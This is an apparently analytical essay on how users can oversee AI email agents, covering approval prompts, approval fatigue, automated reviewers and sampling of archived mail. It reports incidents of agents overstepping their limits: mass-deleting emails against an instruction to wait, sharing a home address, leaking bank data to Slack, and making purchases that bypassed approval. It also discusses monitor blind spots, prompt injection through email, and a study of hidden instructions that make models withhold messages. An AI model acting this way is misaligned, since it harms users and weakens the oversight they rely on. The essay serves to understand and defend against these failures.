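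OpenAI wants its models to use judgment in such gaps. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this as increasingly important as models take more consequential actions. The Spec warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what a person really wants replaces her judgment with its own. In another example from the Spec, a user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. When she asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check whether she wants to make an exception, but when she orders cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask. Most people would agree with both answers, but both depend on understanding why she made the rule, which she never wrote down.

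Dana could add a sentence for each of her three cases. After a year she would have something like the recruiter rule, with the added problem that the agent would interpret every new exception too. Having the agent write out its definitions before it starts would probably help more. If it lists the people it counts as clients, she can check 40 names in a couple of minutes, notice that the friend is among them, and correct the list. She would still have to check that the agent kept to it.

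### How Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction

Even a clear instruction works only while it is in the model's context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

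A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long job fills the window, the software around the model condenses the earlier text, in a process developers call *compaction*, so that the work can continue. Yue had tested the same workflow for weeks on a small practice inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the condensed version left out her instruction to wait, so the model kept working on the plan to tidy the inbox.

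Yue wasn't certain this was the whole explanation. Before the incident, she had searched the agent's settings files and deleted every instruction she found that told it to be proactive, but she thought she might have missed one. Even an alignment researcher who had searched the files couldn't be sure she had read all of her agent's rules.

Yue's instruction was still in the conversation, and anyone reading it would have concluded that the agent had been told to wait. To see the problem, she would have needed to know what text the model was working from when it began deleting. OpenAI's 2025 Spec mentions a related problem in ChatGPT, which shortens conversations that grow too long. The user may not know that this has happened, or which parts the model still has.

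Afterward the agent apologized and told Yue that it had saved her instruction to its memory as a hard rule. This was an improvement if the software loads that memory again after each compaction. But the rule still depended on the model reading and following it. A permission setting that prevented the agent from deleting anything would have been more reliable, because it would have worked even if her instruction was no longer in the model's context.

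### Working out the rule from the decisions

Dana can't read the rule the agent applies, but she can try to reconstruct it from a set of past decisions. She describes each message by a few simple features and looks for a short rule that would have led to the same decisions. Computer scientists have long done this with programs too complicated to read. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik queried a trained neural network and built a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, that gave nearly the same answers. They judged the tree partly by its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it agreed with the network.

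Suppose Dana's log covers 100 client messages, and the agent showed her 60 and archived 40. For each message, she notes the sender, the length, and whether it contains a question or an explicit deadline, recording those last two separately. Another language model could do this labeling, though she should spot-check it. A program then tries simple rules, and the best one it finds is "show the message if it contains a deadline."

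| | Agent showed it | Agent archived it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts "show" | 57 | 5 |
| Rule predicts "archive" | 3 | 35 |

The rule matches the agent's decision in 92 cases out of 100. To judge that score, Dana has to compare it with the score of a rule that ignores the messages. "Show everything" would match 60 of these 100 decisions, so the deadline rule explains a lot. Across all her mail, "archive everything" would match 80 percent of decisions without explaining how the agent chooses, simply because it archives 80 percent of messages. She should also test the rule on decisions that the program didn't use to find it, because a program that tries enough rules will find one that fits by luck. Even if the rule matched 92 out of 100 decisions on new messages, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 96 percent.

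The reconstructed rule already shows Dana that the agent looks for deadlines, which she never asked it to do. The message from her client of nine years is one of the 35 that both the rule and the agent would archive, and she can search those 35 for others like it.

The eight exceptions may matter just as much. Suppose four of the five messages that had a deadline but went to the archive came from the same client, who writes long emails and puts the date in the last paragraph. The agent may be overlooking dates near the end of long messages, and that client hasn't been getting answers by the day he needed them. The other three exceptions, which the agent showed Dana even though they had no deadline, were a complaint, a threat of legal action, and the news that a client's office had flooded. The agent did better than the simple rule on those three. If Dana had stopped at "92 percent", she would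 have missed the agent's worst mistakes and its best decisions.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to this kind of explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, so people can't fully trust it or the model it is supposed to explain. She would rather people use models simple enough to read. Her argument is strong for decisions about bail or medical treatment. But Dana has less at stake in each message, and a readable model would mean going back to something like the filters of 1987, which couldn't have recognized the flood as urgent. She can also use the reconstructed rule to decide what to read, and at half a minute each, the eight exceptions would take her four minutes.

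Several rules may fit equally well, which is a harder problem. If Dana's biggest clients are also the ones who set deadlines, "show messages from big clients" might match 91 of the 100 decisions, and she couldn't tell from her log which rule the agent was following. Craven and Shavlik could query their network about any case, including made-up ones. Dana could similarly give the agent an invented message from a small client with a deadline, and then the same message without the deadline.

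### Correcting a rule once it is visible

People who can see how a program sorts messages may also be able to improve it. Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). Their program sorted forum posts into hockey and baseball folders by counting words. It started with only a few examples, so it made many mistakes. The 77 participants had half an hour to make it as accurate as they could.

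One group could only move posts into the right folder and let the program learn from that. The other group also saw a chart for each prediction that showed which words had counted toward hockey or baseball and how much. They could add a word, remove one, or drag a bar to change its weight, and the program updated its predictions at once.

Participants who saw the explanations scored an average of 15.8 on a test of how well they understood the program, against 10.4 for the others. Their programs were also more accurate, scoring about 85 out of 100 on a standard measure, against 77. They moved an average of only 47 posts into folders, while the other group moved 182, because telling the program why it was wrong was much more efficient than giving it another example.

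The explanations worked partly because the program was simple. It sorted posts by adding up the weights of words, so the chart accurately showed how it reached its decisions, and dragging a bar had exactly the effect the participant expected. A language model has no such list of word weights to show and can only give reasons in words, which are less reliable. Participants could also easily tell whether a post was about hockey or baseball, while Dana may not be sure whether an email deserved her attention.

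In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2025), Leijie Wang and colleagues asked 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for online comments. Participants tried labeling examples, writing rules, and describing to a language model what they wanted removed. The descriptions produced the best filters, but people had trouble refining their filters with all three methods. Some of those writing descriptions began, on their own, to add examples or phrase their instructions like rules.

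Refining is also the hard part for Dana. Once she notices that one client puts his deadlines last, she can tell the agent to read long emails to the end. That instruction might fix those four messages but also make the agent show her every long email with a date in the footer. With the hockey program, she could have seen at once which predictions changed. To check her agent, she would need a way to run it again on the same 100 messages, without letting it send or move anything, and compare the two sets of decisions.

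## Does approving each message give real oversight?

People control their agents every day through *approval prompts*, in which the agent asks for permission before taking a specific action, such as sending a reply it has shown them. This is simpler than labelling 100 messages to work out which rule the agent follows, which few people will ever do. To avoid answering the same question again, the user can usually give a *standing permission*, which covers future actions of the same kind.

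### How prompts and standing permissions work

Muse asks before it sends mail, but Sentinel, a second agent that Meta runs alongside it, decides when to ask. Sentinel allows each action, blocks it, or passes it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta keeps the two agents apart at the system level, according to Gear Live (2026), and Muse can't override Sentinel, according to SiliconANGLE. The approval request also doesn't pass through Muse's model, so a malicious email can't trick the model into rewording it. This is a much stronger safeguard than Summer Yue had with OpenClaw, where the requirement to ask first was only a sentence in the conversation.

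Sentinel doesn't need to get approval for an action that matches a permission the user or Meta has already given. Muse's users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and can let the agent read something without letting it write. Coding agents offer similar choices. In OpenAI's Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. If Codex's automated reviewer refuses an action, the user can overrule it, but only for one more attempt at exactly the same action.

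With email, it is hard to say what counts as the same type of action. Suppose Dana approves a reply telling a client that his report will arrive on Friday, and ticks a box to always allow this type of action. She might mean replies to this client, replies about delivery dates, or all replies. Software can easily limit the approval by recipient or app, but Dana approved the reply because of what it said, which is much harder to turn into a limit.

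### Permissions wider than the user realized

The Muse user who ticked "allow always" was Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber who had asked the agent to sell some things on Facebook Marketplace. He first complained publicly that it had given out his home address without permission, for a sale he had never agreed to. After a Meta executive got involved, Robb explained that he had given permission. Muse had written a message template for the listing that included the pickup address, and he had expected it to check with him before sharing the address. Engadget reports that Muse sent the message to everyone who made an offer because he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time".

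Robb's permission covered sharing the seller's address with a buyer who needed it because they had agreed on a price and a time, but also with someone who had only offered half the asking price and didn't need it. Sentinel probably wouldn't have stepped in, since it checks for permission and Robb had given it.

Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, had tried to keep permissions separate by using two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. One, named "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. In autumn 2026 an employee alerted him to a Slack message that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*. Other executives could see the information for about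 two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*.

Accounts of the cause differ, though they could all be true. Heute reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did, which treated the executives' channel as a suitable place for a report from a "CFO". In *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, Ancell (2026) attributes the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer. Mac first wrote that nobody had asked for the post, and later that his agent had mishandled an ambiguous instruction. Mint adds that the agent mixed up chat groups with similar names.

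Neither of Mac's permissions looks dangerous alone. An agent that can only read a bank account can't share what it finds, and a Slack agent without bank access has no balances to post. The danger came from the connection between them, which Mac didn't know he had allowed. SpaceXAI's team told him it had fixed the problem.

An agent can also act without approval when the approval rule doesn't cover the form its action takes. Mint reports that Annica Benning's agent, from the startup Instinct, bought a bikini when she had only asked to see some options. The agent normally sends her a link to approve any credit card payment, but she says it could skip that step because it paid with store credit. Similarly, if a mail agent's provider requires approval only for emails, the agent might be able to put the same message in a calendar invitation or a comment on a shared document without asking.

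### What one message can't show

Suppose Dana gives her agent no standing permissions and reads every draft. The agent writes 10 drafts a day, or 200 in a month of 20 working days. Half are for large clients and half for small ones, and every client has asked for a call.

| | Agent offers a call this week | Agent offers a call next week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drafts to large clients | 60 | 40 |
| 100 drafts to small clients | 40 | 60 |

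Dana, who reviews each message her agent drafts, approves one that offers a small client a call next week. The draft is polite and accurate, and 40 large clients get the same answer that month, so she has no reason to object. The agent's preference for large clients appears only when she compares the two groups. The approval prompt shows her one draft at a time, so she could read all 200 carefully and still miss the preference. If the agent treated both groups alike, a gap as wide as the one between them would arise by chance only about once in 200 months.

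If the agent learns from Dana's approvals, it will also treat all 200 as evidence that she likes what it is doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Dana's approvals could mislead the agent even if she were fully alert, because she approved each draft without seeing the pattern.

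And Dana gets no prompt at all for the 90 messages a day to which her agent drafts no reply.

### How carefully people read prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* links the March figure to *approval fatigue*, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to what they approve.

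A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a person who catches every harmful one will still approve 97. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests, and boredom can't explain that rate. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to give them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew the study was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

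Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with an automated check, and the dangerous commands didn't threaten anything that belonged to the testers. People guarding their own files would probably do better. The low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the beginning. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could account for some of the decline.

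Developers' descriptions of their own habits are less alarming but support the same conclusion. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them, and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people don't like to admit it. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. But about 77 percent of respondents looked more closely when the agent asked to write or delete something or gain more privileges.

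*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. They set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. When reviewing, many of them relied on the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This saves time, but the plan can't show whether the agent departed from it.

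Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands in the computer's shell, which can do almost anything on the machine. Writing rules in advance may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote rules, while others approved each action or left the decisions to an automated reviewer. Of the three methods, written rules stopped the least overreach. People set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

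### From code to mail

Most of this evidence comes from software work, and there are reasons to expect Dana to review more effectively than developers do. She gets 10 drafts a day, while a developer may get dozens or hundreds of prompts. A shell command can be cryptic even to a professional, but Dana can read an email and knows the recipient, and she has her own business to protect.

In other ways, mail is harder to review than code. An experienced programmer can often spot a dangerous command by reading it, but a bad email may read well. A draft that promises a client a call on Thursday looks fine unless Dana remembers that she will be on a plane then. To notice that a draft is too cool, she has to remember that the client's last message was unusually warm. She also can't test a reply on a client or take it back once he has read it, whereas programmers can test code and restore an earlier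 version.

If Dana caught bad drafts at the testers' rate, she would approve about six out of seven of them. She would probably catch wrong prices and dates much more often. I would expect far less improvement with problems of tone and emphasis, because those drafts contain nothing that looks like an error.

Developers seem reluctant to rely on approval prompts to protect their mail. The respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues use agents for work, yet 59 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Withholding access doesn't help someone who wants an agent to handle her mail.

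### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

Approval fatigue sets in over an afternoon. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people also gradually become worse at overseeing AI agents the longer they do it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. But the operator still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when practice and knowledge matter most. A better machine makes this problem worse because it leaves the operator even fewer chances to practice.

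Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone who uses an agent has to do her own work and supervise the agent at the same time, and she can't follow everything it does. She therefore relies on shortcuts, such as trusting text that sounds fluent. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, makes her less likely to object. If she sees the agent's answer before forming her own, she also tends to stay close to it. Over months, she gets less practice making the kinds of judgments she is supposed to check.

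Careless approvals could also affect the agent, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary and the developer counts her approval as success, training will encourage more summaries of that kind, even if nobody intends it. Those summaries make careless approval even easier.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on early findings about brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. I think Dana is more likely to lose knowledge than skill. When she read all 100 messages, she learned that one client was short of money and that another had fallen out with his partner, but now she reads only 20. After a year, she may judge a draft as well as ever but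 know much less about the person who will receive it.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people overseeing an agent authorize actions in a plan that is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that using them takes attention, which people are short of.

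Some of their remedies would suit a mail agent. Dana could jot down what she wants to say before she opens a draft, so that the agent's version doesn't shape hers. She could review related drafts in a batch, which would make her more likely to notice that small clients were waiting longer for calls. The software could also plant an occasional error, such as a wrong price, and hold the email back if she approved it. One planted error among her 50 drafts a week would soon give her a rough idea of how closely she was reading.

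The other remedies are meant for organizations: shifts, rotation between tasks, and assigning oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output. Dana works alone, so she has nobody to rotate with, and she benefits from the agent's output because she wants her mail finished.

### Letting a second AI system check

Meta executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve reflexively, which would make the agent less safe. If people tire of approving actions, another AI system could check the agent's actions instead. Sentinel does some of this checking for Muse.

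OpenAI has published figures for a similar system in Codex. The agent can work freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, but needs approval for actions outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve each one, based on what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

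The table shows how much the automated checks caught in their developers' tests, with Anthropic's human testers for comparison.

| Who or what checked | Test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Automated check (Anthropic) | The same commands | 89% |
| Automated check, earlier version (Anthropic) | 52 real actions that went too far | 83% |
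| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Invented cases of an agent going too far | 90.3% |
| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Invented attacks through hidden instructions | 99.3% |

In Anthropic's comparison, the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so human approval added almost no protection against this kind of danger.

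The test on real actions is the most realistic, but it included only 52 cases. The check missed about nine, and with so few cases its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a developer might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. A mail agent could similarly take "answer clients quickly" as permission to refund Dana's client $2,000. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the check is arguably a step backward.

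Even so, the company announced on October 22 that automated checks would replace approval prompts by default in new sessions of most Claude apps. The company's test results come only from Claude Code, so they give little indication of how well such a check would judge an email.

A checker is suited to questions with fairly definite answers, such as whether Dana allowed the agent to write to a certain person, or whether a reply includes a card number or another client's figures. It might have stopped Mac's bank balances from reaching Slack. It is much less able to judge whether Dana would want to say a particular thing to a particular person. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), says that many people at OpenAI connect ChatGPT to Slack, and that their colleagues really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with tasks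 they would gladly do if the coworker asked. Such a request could have every permission it needs and leak nothing, but it would still annoy the person who got it.

Part of the difficulty comes from a sensible security measure. Anthropic's check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't read the files and web pages the agent has opened, because attackers can hide instructions there. A client's email carries the same risk, so a check built this way wouldn't read it either. If a client writes that his father has died and the agent drafts two brisk lines about an invoice, the check would see the draft but not the news it answers. Showing it the client's email would help it judge the reply, but would also give an attacker a way to influence it. A checker also can't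 look up what Dana wants to say to the client if she hasn't decided yet, and she may not decide until she has read his email.

Sentinel has nothing to check when Muse skips an email. The automated reviewer in Codex has a similar gap because it examines only actions that leave the sandbox, which excludes most of the agent's work. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer detecting it.

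### Taking part in the decisions

Another answer is to involve people while the agent is still making decisions. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) describe Pista, an agent they built to work this way in Microsoft Excel. Pista first lists its planned steps and assumptions, which the user can edit. It then pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps, and shows the formula and the reason for it. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or try an alternative without losing the original.

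Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, each did one task with Pista and one with an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarized them.

| | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Average length of a prompt, in words | 12.9 | 27.6 |

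Pista most clearly improved people's understanding. After using it, they explained more fully what the agent had done and why, and a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.015). They didn't complete noticeably more of the task. They detected slightly more problems, but the count includes those the tool pointed out, and with 16 people the difference could easily be chance. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. One participant trusted Pista enough to feel less need to check thoroughly, which might lead to complacency.

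Anthropic's data offer some indirect support for involving people earlier. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. Some of those rejections are just revisions, since people expect to change a plan. But revising a plan means thinking about what they want, which people rarely do when asked to approve a single command.

Dana couldn't go through 100 messages a day step by step, and in an early trial of Pista's design, people found that too many small steps disrupted their work. But she could take part in the decisions that affect many messages. On Monday morning, her agent might list the clients who have asked for a call and the day it proposes to offer each one. She would see that it had put the large clients on Tuesday and Wednesday and the small ones in the following week, and she could move some of them before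 it wrote any replies.

She should still compare the list with her sent mail on Friday. Otherwise, she would be making the same assumption as the developers who took an agent's plan as proof of what it had done. The list would also omit any clients whose requests the agent missed, and to find them she would have to look through the mail it archived.

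## How can a user check what the agent filtered out or put off?

People usually complain about a bad reply. If Dana's agent quotes a client the wrong price, the client writes back and she finds out. But when it archived the message from her client of nine years, neither she nor the client had a reason to investigate.

Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006), who worked on spam filters at Microsoft, observed that users care much more about keeping good mail than about avoiding spam. Engineers therefore set most spam filters to let doubtful messages through. A personal agent can't be that cautious, because its job includes putting away genuine mail that the user doesn't need to read.

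### Why people stop checking

In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes having three AI agents, Muse, Dots and Duet, each send him a summary of his inbox every morning. At first he didn't trust them, so he also checked the inbox himself. After a few months he was comfortable leaving it to them, because he had found them very good at picking out what mattered. He has since had Muse build a page that lists the emails he needs to answer.

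Siegler still rejects every reply the agents draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. But he has given up control over the emails he receives, where a mistake might go unnoticed. A mistake in an email he sends would probably come to light anyway.

Siegler had some reason to be confident, because he could compare the agents' choices with his own while he was still reading everything. But he can't have done this with Duet for long, since its preview had opened only five weeks before he published. If one of the agents began to miss more emails after an update, he might find out only when somebody followed up. He jokes that anyone still waiting for a reply should blame his agent, but he has no list of those people.

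### Why the agent doesn't learn from what it hid

Dana can correct her agent when it shows her a newsletter she didn't want, but when it archives an email she needed, she doesn't correct it because she hasn't seen the email. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this situation using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, and the people judges release aren't a random sample of defendants. In Dana's case, the "label" is her opinion of a message, and the agent decides which messages she sees.

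An agent can therefore do badly for a long time without anyone noticing. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) studied Foyer, a personal inbox agent in daily use. Foyer assigned and stored a type for every email, such as "request" or "newsletter". Counting these types couldn't reveal its mistakes, so Lucca compared them with human labels for 231 emails. The stored type was right 28 percent of the time, while calling every email an "update" would have been right 57 percent of the time. Nobody had noticed the problem before this comparison, even though Foyer had been displaying the types all along. Many of the types came from crude keyword rules, so the result doesn't indicate how well current agents sort mail.

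The missing corrections can also make the agent worse. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) finds that when users never open the spam folder, the lack of feedback can severely impair some learning programs. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a program retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up as far from the right answer as its design allows.

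The proof uses an artificial example that also works with mail. Suppose every message Dana receives deserves her attention, and 90 percent are gentle while 10 percent are urgent. Her agent learns a single number, θ, between 0 and 3. It estimates the chance that a message deserves attention as 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) if the message is urgent and 1 / (1 + e^θ) if it is gentle, and shows her every message for which that estimate is at least 50 percent.

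If Dana judged all her mail, the best value of θ would be 0. The agent would then give both kinds of message a 50 percent chance of being wanted and show her all of them. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the agent shows her only the urgent messages. She approves of every one, so the agent raises θ until it reaches 3. It then gives urgent messages a 95 percent chance and gentle ones 5 percent, although she would have wanted to see every gentle message too.

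A real agent is far more flexible than this, and Dana will sometimes come across an archived email while searching for something else. It is also unclear how much current agents learn from corrections, beyond the notes they keep. But Dana's corrections will be skewed toward clients who follow up. If a client writes again after a week of silence, she learns of the mistake and can tell the agent to show her his mail, whereas a more patient client never prompts a correction.

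One remedy is to start lenient. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) finds that, in a simplified case, the best policy uses a threshold that becomes stricter as labels accumulate. Dana could have her agent show her 40 messages a day instead of 20 for the first month. That would take her another 10 minutes a day, and she would correct the agent on the messages it was least sure about.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained, so the lenient judge's cases show outcomes that would otherwise be unknown. Siegler could do something similar with his three agents by checking the emails that only one of them flagged. He would still miss any email that all three overlooked.

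### How many archived messages to read

Dana can also read a random sample of what the agent archived. Suppose it archives 400 messages a week, and eight of them (2 percent) should have reached her. The table shows how long samples of different sizes would take her to read, at half a minute per message, and how likely each is to include at least one of those eight.

| Sample | Total reading time | Chance of at least one mistake |
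|---|---|---|
| 20 messages from one week | 10 minutes | 34% |
| 125 messages from one week | About an hour | 95% |
| 149 messages from a long run of mail | About 75 minutes | 95% |
| 20 messages a week for eight weeks | 80 minutes | 96% |

A user who reads *n* randomly chosen messages from a long run of mail the agent filtered out or put off has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of finding at least one mistake, where *p* is the error rate among those messages. With an error rate of 2 percent, she needs to read 149 messages for a 95 percent chance, since 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. She needs fewer from a single week because each correctly handled message she reads makes the next one more likely to be a mistake.

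Reading twenty archived messages a week is a reasonable routine. Dana shouldn't let the agent choose them, since it might pass over the same messages again. She can sort the week's archive by time, pick one of the first 20 messages at random, and read that one and every twentieth message after it.

She can use this to estimate roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, but she will find few of the wrongly archived messages. A sample of 20 contains, on average, 0.4 of the week's eight mistakes. Even the sample of 125 would leave more than five of them in the archive.

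If Dana finds no mistakes, she can use the *rule of three* to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. After checking *n* messages without finding a mistake, she can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce a clean sample only about 5 percent of the time. For 150 clean messages the limit is 2 percent, or eight mistakes a week. She would need 300 clean messages to lower it to four a week. For 20 clean messages the limit is 15 percent, or 60 mistakes a week. The rule slightly overstates the limit for samples that small, but the exact figure is still 14 percent.

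Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. Dana's thoroughness matters too. If she skims and recognizes only half the mistakes, finding none in 150 messages rules out only error rates above 4 percent.

An error rate of 2 percent can also mean that the agent hides a much larger share of the important messages. Lawyers who use software to search a company's files for evidence distinguish *elusion* from *recall*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Dana's 2 percent is elusion. Suppose 72 of the 100 messages she sees each week deserved her attention. With the eight that the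 agent hid, that makes 80 important messages, so the agent's recall is 90 percent and she is missing one important message in ten.

According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall. They may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success, and the same is true of Dana's much smaller samples.

She also has to decide in advance how long to keep checking. Some legal teams sample the documents they haven't read, resume reviewing if they find anything relevant, and stop once a sample contains nothing relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that a team that repeats the test until it passes is more likely to stop because of a lucky sample. If Dana rewrote her instructions after every bad sample and stopped checking after the first clean one, an agent that never improved would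 have a 96 percent chance of passing within three weeks.

### Where mistakes are likeliest

Dana doesn't have to treat all 400 messages alike. Suppose the week's mail breaks down like this:

| Sender | Archived | Should have reached Dana | Dana reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| People she regularly writes to | 40 | 6 | 12 |
| Other people | 60 | 1 | 5 |
| Newsletters, receipts and notices | 300 | 1 | 3 |

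She still reads 20 messages, but 12 of them are from people she knows, which raises her chance of finding at least one mistake from 34 percent with a plain random sample to 90 percent. If she spent 20 minutes reading all 40 messages from people she knows, she would find all six mistakes. She should still read a few from the other groups, since an automatic notice may be a bank's fraud warning.

To estimate the total number of mistakes, Dana has to work out each group separately. If she finds two mistakes among the 12 messages and none elsewhere, her best estimate is 2/12 of 40, or about seven a week. If she forgot that she had sampled the groups unevenly, she would take 2/20 of 400 and get 40 a week.

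The groups should come from her address book, not from the agent's reading of each email. Lucca found that the best language model he tested identified the sender's relationship to the owner correctly only 60 percent of the time. Copying the relationship from earlier emails from the same address was possible for only 63 percent of the emails, but it was right 98.6 percent of the time when it was.

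Dana could also focus on doubtful cases if her agent records how certain it was. Suppose it marks 50 of the 400 messages as borderline, and four of the eight mistakes are among them. If she checked 20 of those 50 at random, she would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. But she would miss any mistakes the agent was confident about, so she should check some of the other messages too. Lucca looked for doubtful cases partly by picking emails on which several models disagreed. He treated the results as a stress test because systems go wrong more often on such emails than on ordinary mail.

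His study also shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to omissions. A simple program that weighted the words in each email was the most accurate at judging both whether an email needed a reply and whether it was noise. Yet it ignored 18 percent of the emails that needed a reply or some other action, while the best of the large language models ignored 4 percent. Lowering the program's threshold for acting reduced its share to 10 percent. The percentages are based on only 68 such emails from one inbox, so the exact gap is uncertain.

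Mistakes can also cluster by topic, sometimes by design. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six models an inbox of 20 messages and a hidden instruction that discouraged them from showing the user messages on a certain subject, such as billing complaints. When the instructions also permitted manipulation, four of the models withheld those messages more often than others the user should have seen, by more than 25 percentage points. Claude almost never did. The experiment isn't evidence that any mail product contains such an instruction, but a random sample would be a slow way to discover one. If five of Dana's 400 archived messages were billing complaints, a sample of 20 would contain none of them 77 percent of the time. It would be faster to search the archive for "invoice", which would take her a minute.

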